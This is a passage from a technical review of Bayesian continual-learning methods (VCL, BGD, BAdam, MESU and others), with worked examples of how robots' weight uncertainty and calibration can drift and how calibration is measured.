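Standard EWC also makes its predictions with one set of weights. The variances shape its training but have no direct effect on its confidence.

### Variational continual learning

The method of Nguyen and colleagues, variational continual learning (VCL), keeps a distribution over the weights and uses it for predictions too. It chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The usual family gives every weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats the weights' uncertainties as independent of one another, which is the mean-field approximation. After each task t, VCL picks the distribution q_t that maximises

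Σ E[log p(label | image, θ)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1}).

The first term is the log-likelihood of the new labels, averaged over weights drawn from q_t. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. For a single weight with old mean m and old standard deviation s, it equals

log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − ½.

The (μ − m)² term is EWC's spring, with stiffness 1/s². The other terms penalise changes in σ, so the learner narrows its uncertainty only as far as the new data justify. In the one-weight example, this objective gives exactly 1.8 and 1/10 because the true posterior is normal and so belongs to the family. Nguyen and colleagues note that VCL is exact only if the true posterior belongs to the family at every step, and that otherwise its errors may accumulate.

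VCL finds μ and σ by building on the method of *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), which draws random weights from the current distribution, measures the loss, and adjusts both numbers by gradient descent. VCL therefore uses the loss over a region of weights, while the Laplace approximation uses the curvature at one point. VCL also has no λ to tune. Nguyen and colleagues write that variational inference is "generally thought to return better uncertainty estimates" than Laplace's method, but their classification experiments reported accuracy, which doesn't measure the quality of uncertainty estimates.

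Accuracy may reveal little about whether a learner's uncertainty is calibrated. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (2020) describes a variant that multiplies the KL term by a factor β, and obtains a form of EWC as β approaches zero. With β = 0.1 throughout the one-weight example, the mean still ends at 1.8, but the variance falls from 1/10 to 1/100, which makes the standard deviation about three times too small. A test that used only the mean weight would show no change in how well the learner remembers task A.

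### Uncertainty as a learning rate

If σ shows which weights matter, a learner can use it to set how fast each weight changes. *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called UCB. After each task, UCB multiplies the learning rate of each weight's mean by that weight's σ, so a weight with σ = 0.001 has a learning rate a hundred times lower than one with σ = 0.1. On a sequence of eight image collections, with the task identity supplied, UCB averaged 84.0% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for EWC.

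UCB's σ is a good guide to which weights to protect, but it is hard to interpret as the uncertainty that remains after all the data so far. The training objective uses the same fixed prior centred on zero for every task, instead of replacing it with the posterior from the previous task. In the one-weight example with a flat prior, the objective for task B is therefore optimized at mean 0 and variance 1, as if task A had never happened. The low learning rate slows the mean's drift towards 0 but doesn't apply to σ, because UCB worked best when σ kept its normal learning rate.

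Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD), from Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, does use the old posterior as the new prior, and does so at every training step. It therefore never needs to know when a task has changed, which suits a robot whose surroundings change gradually. Each sampled weight is μ + εσ, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Setting the derivatives of the variational objective to zero gives two equations, and BGD solves them approximately with one step from the old values:

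μ_new = μ − η σ² E[g]

σ_new = σ √(1 + (½ σ E[gε])²) − ½ σ² E[gε].

Here g is the slope of the loss at the sampled weight, E is an average over several samples, and η is a learning rate. The derivation has η = 1, but Zeno and colleagues made η adjustable because the approximate step can converge slowly.

The first rule is ordinary gradient descent with a separate learning rate, ησ², for each weight. The second changes σ according to whether g and ε tend to have the same sign. If μ lies at the bottom of a valley in the loss, a positive ε puts the sample on the right-hand slope, where g is positive, and a negative ε puts it on the left-hand slope, where g is negative. The product gε is positive in both cases, and a positive average makes σ shrink. On a hilltop, g and ε have opposite signs and σ grows, while on flat ground σ stays the same. For small σ, E[gε] is roughly the curvature times σ.

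If the loss is quadratic, solving the equations exactly makes the precisions add, as before. BGD's single approximate step comes close to the exact solution. Starting from a mean of 2 and a variance of 1/9, one step on task B gives a mean of 1.78 and a variance of 0.099.

Trained networks behave roughly as the argument predicts. After Zeno and colleagues trained a network on a first task with scrambled digits, most of its weights still had a σ close to the initial 0.06, while a small fraction had a σ far below that. This fraction grew with each further task.

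Training repeatedly on the same data makes the learner overconfident, because the recursion counts each pass as new evidence. In the one-weight example, twenty passes over task B bring the mean to about 0.58 and the standard deviation to 0.18, roughly what twenty times as much data would justify. Zeno and colleagues trained for 20 to 300 passes per task in their scrambled-digit experiments. The loss surfaces of real networks have flat and downward-curving regions that counteract the shrinking, and σ did not collapse to zero even after 5,000 passes over a set of digits, though a σ above zero can still be much too small.

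### BAdam and the meaning of its σ

Foster and Brintrup trace BGD's forgetting partly to slow convergence. While the means are far from a good solution, σ stays large and the weights remain too easy to change. BAdam speeds up the means by borrowing from Adam, a widely used training algorithm that keeps a running average m of the slope and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) E[g]

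v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) (E[g])²

μ ← μ − η σ² m̂ / (√v̂ + γ).

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old slopes fade, m̂ and v̂ correct for the averages starting at zero, and γ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rule for σ is the same as in BGD. In class-incremental tests on digits, BAdam doubled the accuracy of earlier prior-based methods.

BGD's two rules come from the same objective, so at η = 1 the new mean and the new σ are consistent with each other. BAdam keeps the rule for σ but replaces the rule for the mean. Dividing by √v̂ removes the scale of the slope, so a steady slope of 200 moves the mean no further than a steady slope of 2. In the one-weight example with η = 0.01, the value that Foster and Brintrup used for digits, BAdam's first step on task B moves the mean from 2 to 1.999. The same step lowers σ from 0.33 to 0.32, which would be right if the learner had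 absorbed the evidence from task B, but the mean has barely moved towards the 1.8 that this evidence supports. A larger η would move the mean further, but η is chosen for accuracy and does not appear in the rule for σ.

Foster and Brintrup trained the same kind of network on the same digits with BGD and BAdam, starting σ at 0.01 both times. BGD's values ended close to 0.01, whereas BAdam's spread out much more. A posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the data, so the two results cannot both be right. BAdam's might be better if BGD had not finished learning. Finding out would require comparing both with a more accurate posterior, which is feasible for a very small network.

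There are ways to use Adam that keep closer to the theory. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) uses it as a tool for optimising the means and variances in VCL's own objective, so a better optimiser should only bring the learner closer to the same solution. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, derived Adam-like steps from the variational objective. In their method, Vadam, a running average s of squared slopes scales the mean's steps and also determines the uncertainty:

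σ = 1/√(Ns + λ),

where N is the number of training examples and λ is here the precision of the prior. Vadam is not a continual learner as it stands, because its prior is fixed.

Even Vadam's σ is biased, because Vadam averages the slopes over a batch of examples before squaring them, and near a minimum the slopes largely cancel. Khan and colleagues prove a formula showing that batches of 100 from 10,000 examples can reduce the estimated curvature to about 1% of the intended value, which would make σ up to ten times too large if the prior is weak. Good predictions on familiar data are weak evidence that σ is right. In a small test with handwritten threes and fives, Vadam predicted about as well as a method without this bias, but its posterior was clearly further from the best mean-field solution.

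It is safest to interpret σ in BAdam as a measure of how strongly to protect each weight, because the derivation that justified calling it posterior uncertainty no longer applies to the algorithm. σ still contains information about curvature, and confidence computed from it might be useful.

### From uncertain weights to confidence in a prediction

A supervisor needs to know how likely "pouch" is to be right, not how uncertain weight number 40,312 is. A Bayesian network gets from one to the other by averaging its output over the posterior:

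p(label | image, data) = ∫ p(label | image, θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a deep network, so the computer draws several sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each set, and averages the probabilities. Suppose five sampled networks give "pouch" probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90%, 40% and 26%. The arm's confidence is their average, 70%, and their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. If all five had given 70%, the average would be the same but the uncertainty would be aleatoric.

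When a model predicts a quantity, the variances from the two kinds of uncertainty add. If the model multiplies an input x by a weight w, and w has a variance of 1/10, then the prediction has a variance of x²/10 plus the variance of the noise. The standard deviation due to w is 0.16 at x = 0.5 and 0.95 at x = 3. A controller that uses the prediction's uncertainty to decide how far to stay from a limit would leave more room at inputs where the uncertainty in w has a larger effect.

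Averaging over sampled networks is computationally demanding for a robot. If one pass through the network takes 20 milliseconds, ten passes in a row take 200, and the arm can make 5 decisions a second instead of 50. Running the passes in parallel saves time but needs more memory and a larger processor. For a VLA model with two billion weights, each sampled network also requires two billion random numbers. Using few samples makes the confidence estimate noisy. If the samples disagree as much as the five networks above, the average of ten has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the average of 100 still has one of about 3. An arm that acts only when its confidence is above 95% could therefore ask for help on one attempt and act on the next with the same image.

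Training is also slower. On a desktop graphics card, Zeno and colleagues measured 7.8 seconds per pass over the data for ordinary training, 18.9 seconds for BGD with two samples, and 83.8 seconds with ten. Accuracy was no better with ten samples than with two, although that does not show whether two are enough to learn a good σ.

Predicting with the means alone saves time, as Zeno and colleagues did in one of their image experiments. This takes a single pass but leaves σ out of the prediction. A less drastic option is a Bayesian last layer, which *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) compares with a fully Bayesian network. The image passes once through ordinary fixed layers, and only the final layer has uncertain weights. That layer's posterior can be exact when the network predicts a quantity with normal noise, but it omits uncertainty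 about the features that the earlier layers extract. If those layers extract almost the same features from a pouch and a bag, the last layer's predictions will be confident for both.

### What the mean-field approximation discards

EWC, UCB, BGD, BAdam and the usual form of VCL ignore correlations between the weights' uncertainties. This saves a lot of memory, but the error it causes can be largest on unfamiliar inputs.

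Suppose a model adds two features of a package, each multiplied by its own weight. The two features always occur together in the training data, so the data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but not how it divides between the weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the model trains on 100 examples with a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10 for the sum but 0.71 for each weight. The posterior also captures the dependence between the weights, since if one is higher than expected, the other must be lower.

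A mean-field posterior cannot represent this trade-off. To keep the sum accurate, it has to give each weight a narrow distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Predictions for familiar packages are then slightly too uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.10. For a pouch with only the first feature, the exact standard deviation is 0.71, but the mean-field one is 0.10, seven times too small. The approximation also makes the network harder to train on new data, because it restricts changes to each weight even though fitting the old data only requires their sum to stay the same.

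Some methods keep dependencies between weights that mean-field approximations drop. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) derives updates for the full table of these dependencies, for a compressed form of it, and for the diagonal alone. Zhu and Kuruoğlu (2024), in *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning*, use a full quadratic approximation on a small network placed after a fixed, pretrained image network. In many image tests, this performed about as well as training on all the data at once. They acknowledge that the approach does not scale to large networks, but a robot with a good fixed vision system might need to update only a small part.

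### What the derivation promises about calibration

An exact Bayesian learner is guaranteed to be calibrated on average if the true weights come from its prior and the labels follow its model. Under those conditions, its confidence in a prediction equals the probability that the prediction is correct given all the data it has seen.

The guarantee holds after every update, without a separate calibration test. It also covers new kinds of input, as long as the model still correctly describes how inputs lead to labels. This would be close to ideal for a robot that changes every night. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the worlds the prior allows, and a given robot works in only one of them. It also depends on three conditions.

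Resisting forgetting requires a correct model, in which some single setting of the weights describes both the old and the new data. A network with no output for pouches fails this requirement as soon as the first pouch arrives, whichever weights it samples. A model also fails if the brakes have worn between January and April but it treats stops in both months as results of the same dynamics. Kessler and colleagues show that even exact inference can lead to forgetting when the model is wrong.

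A correct prior expresses which weights are plausible before training. Zeno and colleagues start each weight's mean at a random value with a standard deviation of 0.06 or less, which amounts to believing that the right weight is almost certainly close to a random number. Foster and Brintrup tuned BAdam's initial standard deviation for performance, usually choosing a value between 0.005 and 0.02, and found the results fairly sensitive to it. More data reduce the prior's influence, but least for the weights that matter mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

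Inference has to be accurate, meaning that the computed posterior is close to the exact one. Diagonal approximations, repeated passes over the same data, tuned multipliers and small numbers of samples all move it away from the exact posterior, some making it overconfident and others underconfident. These errors might partly cancel, but there is no mathematical reason to expect that.

Foster and Brintrup say that both BGD and BAdam provide calibrated uncertainty, but neither they nor Zeno and colleagues report results comparing the networks' confidence with their accuracy.

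## Why Bayesian learners can become overconfident over time

A learner can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be badly overconfident if its model assumes that the world doesn't change. Approximate inference adds further problems, but the basic fault is clearest in a very small model with no approximations.

### Exact updating in a world that changes

Kessler and colleagues consider a model with one unknown, a fixed mean θ, and give it 220 observations one at a time. The first 110 scatter around −1 and the next 110 around +1. These could be the stopping errors, in units of 10 cm, of a mobile robot that on average stops 10 cm short of its target with new brakes and 10 cm past it with worn brakes.

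The model treats each observation as θ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ₀², the posterior after t observations has

1/variance = 1/σ₀² + t/σ²

mean = variance × (sum of the observations)/σ².

If σ is 0.5 and σ₀² is 1, the posterior precision after the first task is 1 + 110/0.25 = 441, so the posterior mean is about −1 with a standard deviation of 0.048. The 95% prediction interval for the next observation, which includes the noise, runs from −1.98 to −0.01. It contains about 95% of new observations from that task, but only about 2% of observations made once the brakes have worn.

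After all 220 observations, the two halves of the data cancel out, leaving a posterior mean near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.034. The 95% prediction interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98 but contains only about 49% of new observations from each task. The model also assigns a 95% probability to θ lying within 0.07 of zero, although the two real means are each about 30 posterior standard deviations away.

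The inference was exact, but it wrongly assumed that one value of θ produced all the data. As in the one-weight example, the posterior narrows whether or not the data agree. A hundred times as much data from each task would shrink its standard deviation to 0.0034 but leave the coverage at about 48%. If the robot kept its worn brakes, the posterior mean would slowly move toward the value of θ for those brakes, but the interval would cover 90% of new observations only after about 560 observations from the second task.

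The problem is harder to see when tasks have unequal amounts of data. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, the mean ends at 0.82. The interval then covers about 94% of new observations from the second task but only 5% from the first, while the posterior standard deviation is still 0.034. Kessler and colleagues derive an update of the same form for single weights in a Bayesian neural network, assuming a quadratic loss and slowly drifting weights. A large recent task can therefore outweigh a small old one in such a network too.

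Part of the overconfidence comes from fixing the noise level in advance. A model that also estimated the noise would find a standard deviation of about 1.12, and its interval of roughly ±2.2 would contain 99% of observations from either task. This is safer, but the model would treat brake wear as aleatoric uncertainty, so the robot would have no reason to gather more data or call a mechanic.

Kessler and colleagues suggest a better model, a mixture with a separate mean for each task. It would give an interval of about ±1.8 when the current task is unknown, and a narrower one around the right mean when the task is known. However, somebody has to choose that model before the brakes wear. Kessler and colleagues point out that checking whether a model suits every task takes data from every task, which a robot learning in use does not have.

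### Passing a sampled posterior from task to task

A neural network is much more flexible than a single mean, and one setting of its weights can often handle all the tasks. Kessler and colleagues therefore asked whether accurate inference would prevent forgetting in a network known to be able to learn every task. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws sets of weights by simulating a particle that moves through the space of possible weights. In the long run, its samples come from the exact posterior. HMC is the usual reference method for small networks, but it requires a huge amount of computation for large ones.

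The network had two layers and 10 hidden units. It learned five toy tasks in sequence. In each task, it had to separate circles from squares on a plane, in a region further to the right than in the previous task. When the same network trained on all five tasks together, it classified every test point correctly, so a single set of weights can suit all five tasks.

For each task, the researchers ran 20 sampling chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each, and continued for 10,000 more. This produces a list of sampled weights, but the next task needs a prior with a formula, so they fitted a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of normal distributions) to the samples and used it as the prior for the next round of HMC. Unlike the single normal distribution in VCL, a mixture can represent several separate peaks.

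Across ten random seeds, the network still forgot its earlier tasks. It was not noticeably better than VCL with one output shared by all tasks, and was clearly worse than VCL with a separate output for each task. The separate outputs, which require someone to tell the network which task it is doing, probably preserved more knowledge than the posterior did. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results.

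The experiment is weaker evidence against exact Bayesian updating than it may seem. The sampling was close to exact, but the density estimate used to carry the posterior from one task to the next was not, and Kessler and colleagues concede that this is the weak point. The mixture removed probability from regions of weight space that mattered for the next task. They had checked that networks drawn from the mixture were as accurate on the current task as the HMC samples, but this did little to test regions that become important only later.

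Small errors in such regions can have large effects, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Suppose the true posterior gives a region a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the fitted mixture gives it 1 in a billion. If the next task's data favour that region by 10,000 to 1, its probability should rise to 91%. With the mixture as the prior, it rises to only 0.001%. Normalising flows, a more flexible kind of density estimate, did not solve the problem because they were numerically unstable inside HMC.

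The researchers measured accuracy, so the experiment shows forgetting but not how overconfident the network became. It also suggests that a robot cannot count on its posterior staying accurate over many updates. If an accurate posterior is this hard to pass on with 10 hidden units, a diagonal approximation for millions of weights is likely to lose much more information.

Kessler and colleagues conclude that continual learners should stop relying on repeated Bayesian updates of all the weights. Their alternative, ProtoCL, uses an ordinary network to turn each image into a short list of numbers. It represents each class as a normal distribution around a typical point, or prototype, and applies Bayes' rule exactly to the prototypes' positions and the class frequencies. A package arm could add a prototype for pouches without moving the one for bags. In class-incremental digit classification,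 ProtoCL reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for VCL.

Some of that advantage comes from replay, because ProtoCL stores 200 examples per task to stop the network from shifting the old prototypes. VCL with stored examples reached 53.0%. ProtoCL also does not represent uncertainty in the network's weights, and it still has no output for an unknown kind of package.

### Certainty that grows with every batch

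Overconfidence can also build up when the data never contradict each other, because every new set of data adds to a weight's precision. If a robot learns from a long stream of small batches, and H is the average curvature of one batch's loss for a given weight, then after t batches

1/variance = 1/σ²_prior + Ht.

For large t, the variance is therefore about 1/(Ht), which falls towards zero. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) derives the same scaling for mean-field learners and calls the result overconfidence.

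If the batches are independent, the world is fixed and the model is right, the variance *should* fall as 1/(Ht), and a learner that stayed more uncertain would be underconfident. The learner becomes overconfident when the batches carry less new information than the formula assumes. For example, a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 1,800 images a minute, most of them nearly identical to the one before. If those images carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, a learner that counts them all as independent will report a standard deviation more than nine times too small.

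The same shrinkage stops the robot from learning, because in BGD and similar methods the variance also acts as the learning rate. If a new batch prefers the value m, the slope is H(μ − m), and the step is

H(m − μ)/(Ht) = (m − μ)/t.

After 10,000 batches, a new batch moves the weight only a ten-thousandth of the way to the value that batch supports. Bonnet and colleagues call this inability to learn catastrophic remembering. This is bad for a robot because its estimates look most certain when it is least able to correct them.

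BGD and BAdam have no separate mechanism to restore uncertainty once σ has shrunk. BGD's σ did not collapse in the long digit experiment by Zeno and colleagues, but Bonnet and colleagues saw the variances collapse when training a closely related diagonal method on handwritten digits for 1,000 passes.

### How a memory window stops the shrinkage

Bonnet and colleagues propose a method called Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), which aims for the posterior given only the last N batches. Each update has to bring in the newest batch and take out the one that has just left the window:

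new posterior ∝ old posterior × p(newest batch | θ) / p(oldest batch | θ).

The robot has already deleted the oldest batch, so it cannot calculate the last factor. MESU's way around this is to assume that all N batches in the window contributed equally. Dividing the old posterior by the original prior gives the contribution of the whole window, and the Nth root of that stands in for one batch. For a normal distribution, taking the Nth root divides the precision by N. Writing P for the current precision and P₀ for the prior's, the update becomes

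P_new = P + H − (P − P₀)/N.

The new batch adds H, and forgetting removes one Nth of everything learned beyond the prior. Growth stops when the two amounts are equal, at P = NH + P₀. The variance then settles at

1/(NH + 1/σ²_prior).

The learner thus ends up about as certain as if it had seen N batches, however many it has really seen. MESU's actual rules for a weight's σ and μ make the same change in small steps:

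σ_new = σ − (σ²/2) ∂C/∂σ + σ(σ²_prior − σ²)/(2Nσ²_prior)

μ_new = μ − σ² ∂C/∂μ + σ²(μ_prior − μ)/(Nσ²_prior).

C is the loss on the new batch, averaged over the uncertain weights. The last term in each rule pulls the weight back towards its prior. With an infinite window, those terms vanish and the rules become BGD's rules for small updates.

For a weight with H = 1 and a prior variance of 1, a window of 100 batches has the following effect.

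| Batches seen | Standard deviation, no window | Standard deviation, N = 100 | Effect of next batch, no window | Effect of next batch, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The next batch moves the weight some fraction of the way towards the value that best fits that batch, and that fraction is the batch's effect. After 10,000 batches, the learner with a window has a standard deviation ten times larger than the learner without one, and a variance a hundred times larger. If the right value of the weight then changed, the learner with a window would move about 63% of the way to the new value in the next 100 batches, while the learner without one would move about 1%.

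Each update removes a share of all the accumulated evidence, so a batch fades from the window gradually. With N = 100, about 37% of a batch's influence remains after 100 further batches and 5% after 300.

A finite variance can still be wrong. If the world stays fixed, the fading average in this example has an actual error of about 0.07, so the reported 0.10 is somewhat too cautious. Just after the right value jumps by 1, the learner still reports 0.10 and is badly overconfident. N is in effect a guess about how quickly the world changes, and the update rule cannot learn it from the data.

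### The price of forgetting on purpose

A window discards old knowledge by design. In the braking example, a window of 20 observations brings the mean to 0.98 by the end of the second task. The 95% interval then covers about 96% of new observations with worn brakes, but only 3% with new brakes. When a mechanic replaces the brakes, the robot's first predictions will be confident but wrong, and it will have to relearn how new brakes behave.

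In a test by Bonnet and colleagues with 200 tasks, a method without a window had higher average accuracy across all of them, although MESU was better on recent ones. Their other tests suggest that larger networks can work with longer windows, because more of their weights remain free to change.

The assumption of equal contributions would also make the package arm from the table lose much of what it knew about packages merely because none had arrived. Suppose the conveyor is empty for 300 batches, so they contain no information about a weight the arm uses for packages. Each batch still removes 1% of the evidence behind that weight. Over the 300 batches, the weight's precision falls from 101 to 5.9, its standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.41, and its mean moves about a sixth of the way back to the prior.

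Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks differ in size and complexity, but defend the assumption because it gives a simple rule that worked in their experiments. For a robot, the worst case is probably knowledge that is rarely needed but important, such as what a child's hand on the conveyor looks like. The researchers suggest combining MESU with a few stored examples of rare, critical cases. They point to an earlier method by Kurle and colleagues, which gives old data exponentially decreasing weight and replays a small stored set. An engineer might also suspend forgetting while the conveyor is empty, though the robot would need a way to recognise when a batch contains nothing useful.

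### Too little uncertainty between familiar regions

MESU's window keeps the weights' uncertainties from vanishing, but as a mean-field method, MESU still ignores correlations between the weights. This can make a network overconfident even about inputs that lie between clusters of the data it was trained on.

Suppose a robot has learned how far its arm sags under packages of about 1 kg and about 5 kg, and has never lifted one of 3 kg. Its predictions should be less certain at 3 kg. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain why a simple mean-field network cannot express this. If the network has one hidden layer with fixed input weights, the variance of its output is

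Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] hᵢ(x)² + Var[b],

where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ is the weight that connects it to the final output, and b is a constant offset. With the common ReLU units, hᵢ is zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Its square is flat and then curves upward. A sum of such curves can have a valley in the middle but never a hill, so the variance at 3 kg cannot exceed the larger of the variances at 1 kg and 5 kg. Correlated weights would add further terms, some of them negative. These could cancel the variance near the data and leave it high in between.

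In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove a slightly looser limit for networks whose input weights are also uncertain. On certain lines through the input space, the variance at a point between the two ends cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those ends. The limit applies here if engineers shift the inputs so that 3 kg becomes zero, as they commonly do. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can then be at most 0.14 in the middle.

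This limit follows from treating the weights as independent, so no choice of prior or training algorithm can remove it. It applies whether a learner sets the weights' variances by VCL's objective or by BGD's rules. When the researchers ran HMC on the same kind of network, the uncertainty between two clusters of data was much larger, so the low uncertainty came from the approximation rather than the model.

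Adding layers helps in theory, as the same paper proves that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can come as close as desired to any continuous pattern of means and variances. But training did not produce these good solutions. Between the clusters, the trained networks' standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and extra depth did not fix this. Even when a network started with suitable uncertainty there, further training removed it.

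*Liberty or Depth* (2020), by Farquhar, Smith and Gal, gives a more favorable view of deep mean-field networks. On a small synthetic data set, a network with one hidden layer showed little extra uncertainty between the clusters, while one with three layers showed a significant amount. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) presents the same comparison and notes that the three-layer network still showed less of it than HMC did. The experimenters also tried different balances between the prior and the data and chose a suitable one. Foong, Burt and colleagues did not, which may explain part of the disagreement. Depth probably makes good uncertainty estimates possible but not reliable.

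A randomly chosen test set can easily miss the problem because it comes from the same regions as the training data. Foong, Li and colleagues therefore sorted several standard data sets by one input at a time, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. Mean-field networks that had done well on random test sets failed badly on two of the data sets. An older method, the Laplace approximation, did well on both kinds of test in a version that keeps all the correlations between weights and treats the network as linear around its trained weights. This version has to invert the full matrix of curvatures, so doubling the number of weights makes that step take about eight times as much computation.

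Poor uncertainty estimates in the middle of the data can also mislead a learner about which examples to collect. Foong, Burt and colleagues used data about a ship's propulsion system and let each method choose 50 training examples, always taking the one with the highest predicted variance. They scaled the data so that always predicting zero would give an error near 1. With exact inference in a very wide network, the chosen examples gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random ones. A mean-field network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94 with its own choices, which left out whole clusters near the centre of the data, and 0.15 with random ones. With four hidden layers, its choices were about as good as random ones.

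A robot that asks people to label its least certain images relies on the same principle, so it could ask about the wrong ones. The evidence comes mainly from problems with few input variables, and the effect in large image networks is less clear. Learned models of a robot's own motion often have few inputs, and their data arrive in clusters, one for each load or floor surface the robot has encountered.

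Mean-field approximations can also make a network underconfident. The networks of Foong, Burt and colleagues were somewhat underconfident at the data clusters, and *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) is about errors of this kind.

### Restoring correlations and checking against a reference

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to keep correlations between weights while storing fewer numbers. It writes each layer's table of weights as the product of two narrow tables and puts the uncertainty on their entries, so weights that share an entry vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the mean-field approximation stores a mean and a variance for each weight, which is two million numbers. Storing a mean and a variance for each entry of two ten-column tables takes about 40,000.

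The saving comes from allowing only weight tables that such a product can form, which may exclude some that the robot needs. The method also uses the usual variational training objective, so if a robot used each posterior as the next prior, the variances would still shrink and its certainty would grow with every batch, unless it added something like MESU's window.

Another approach models uncertainty directly in the network's outputs instead of its weights, because a controller uses the uncertainty of predictions. On synthetic data with two separated clusters, the method in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) was suitably uncertain in the gap between them, where mean-field inference was overconfident.

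*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner, 2026), from a neighbouring field, studies networks that learn from simulations to produce posteriors directly. These networks can go wrong when real data differ from the simulations, so the researchers kept training them on incoming unlabelled real data, using a measure of whether their answers were consistent with Bayes' rule. They added either replay or elastic weight consolidation to limit forgetting.

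In three case studies, both versions came closer to a Monte Carlo reference than training on simulations alone did. The posteriors described the parameters of statistical models much smaller than a robot's network, but comparing them with a trusted reference tests the uncertainty itself. A similar comparison after each update of a small motion model would show whether its variances were shrinking faster than the evidence justified.

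## How calibration is measured

Comparing a learner's posterior with a trusted reference is feasible only for small models. A calibration test needs no access to the weights. Over many trials, a tester records how confident the robot was and whether it was right, then compares the two. The hard parts are summarising that comparison fairly and collecting enough trials.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

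A network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice, so testers group predictions of similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Suppose the package arm makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins.

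| Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 70% | 5 points underconfident |
| 300 | 85% | 79% | 6 points overconfident |
| 500 | 97% | 91% | 6 points overconfident |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

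Here it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points.

The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so a supervisor who sees only 5.8 cannot tell whether the arm takes too many risks or asks for help too often. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. For the arm, these are 4.8 and 1.0 points.

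Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If half the predictions in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the gap between them is zero. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but each would contain fewer predictions.

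ECE does not measure sharpness. The arm is right on 83.2% of all packages, so if it reported 83.2% confidence for every package, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help decide which packages to ask about.

### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

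Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a standard way of dividing it in two. If a is the actual success rate among predictions with confidence c, then

Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small if the confidence separates near-certain successes from near-certain failures. If all predictions in a bin have that bin's average confidence, the arm's two terms are 0.003 and 0.133, for a total of 0.136. Always reporting 83.2% would give 0 and 0.140. The original network therefore has the better Brier score, while the constant answer has the better ECE.

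The Brier score also rewards useful distinctions, which makes it harder to interpret as a measure of calibration. More than 97% of the arm's score comes from the second term, so a better score after an update could just mean that the packages were easier that week.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) also combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, but it punishes confident mistakes much more:

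NLL = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ)].

A failure at 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) sum. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still about 1, while the NLL penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite. The NLL's steeper penalty suits a robot whose confident mistakes are dangerous. But if a robot is 99.99% confident in each of 100 trials and one fails, that failure accounts for 99.9% of the NLL total, and a success mislabelled as a failure would have the same effect.

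### Distances and forces

For a continuous quantity such as a stopping distance or a grip force, the model predicts an interval and the tester measures coverage:

coverage = (number of outcomes inside their intervals) / (number of predictions).

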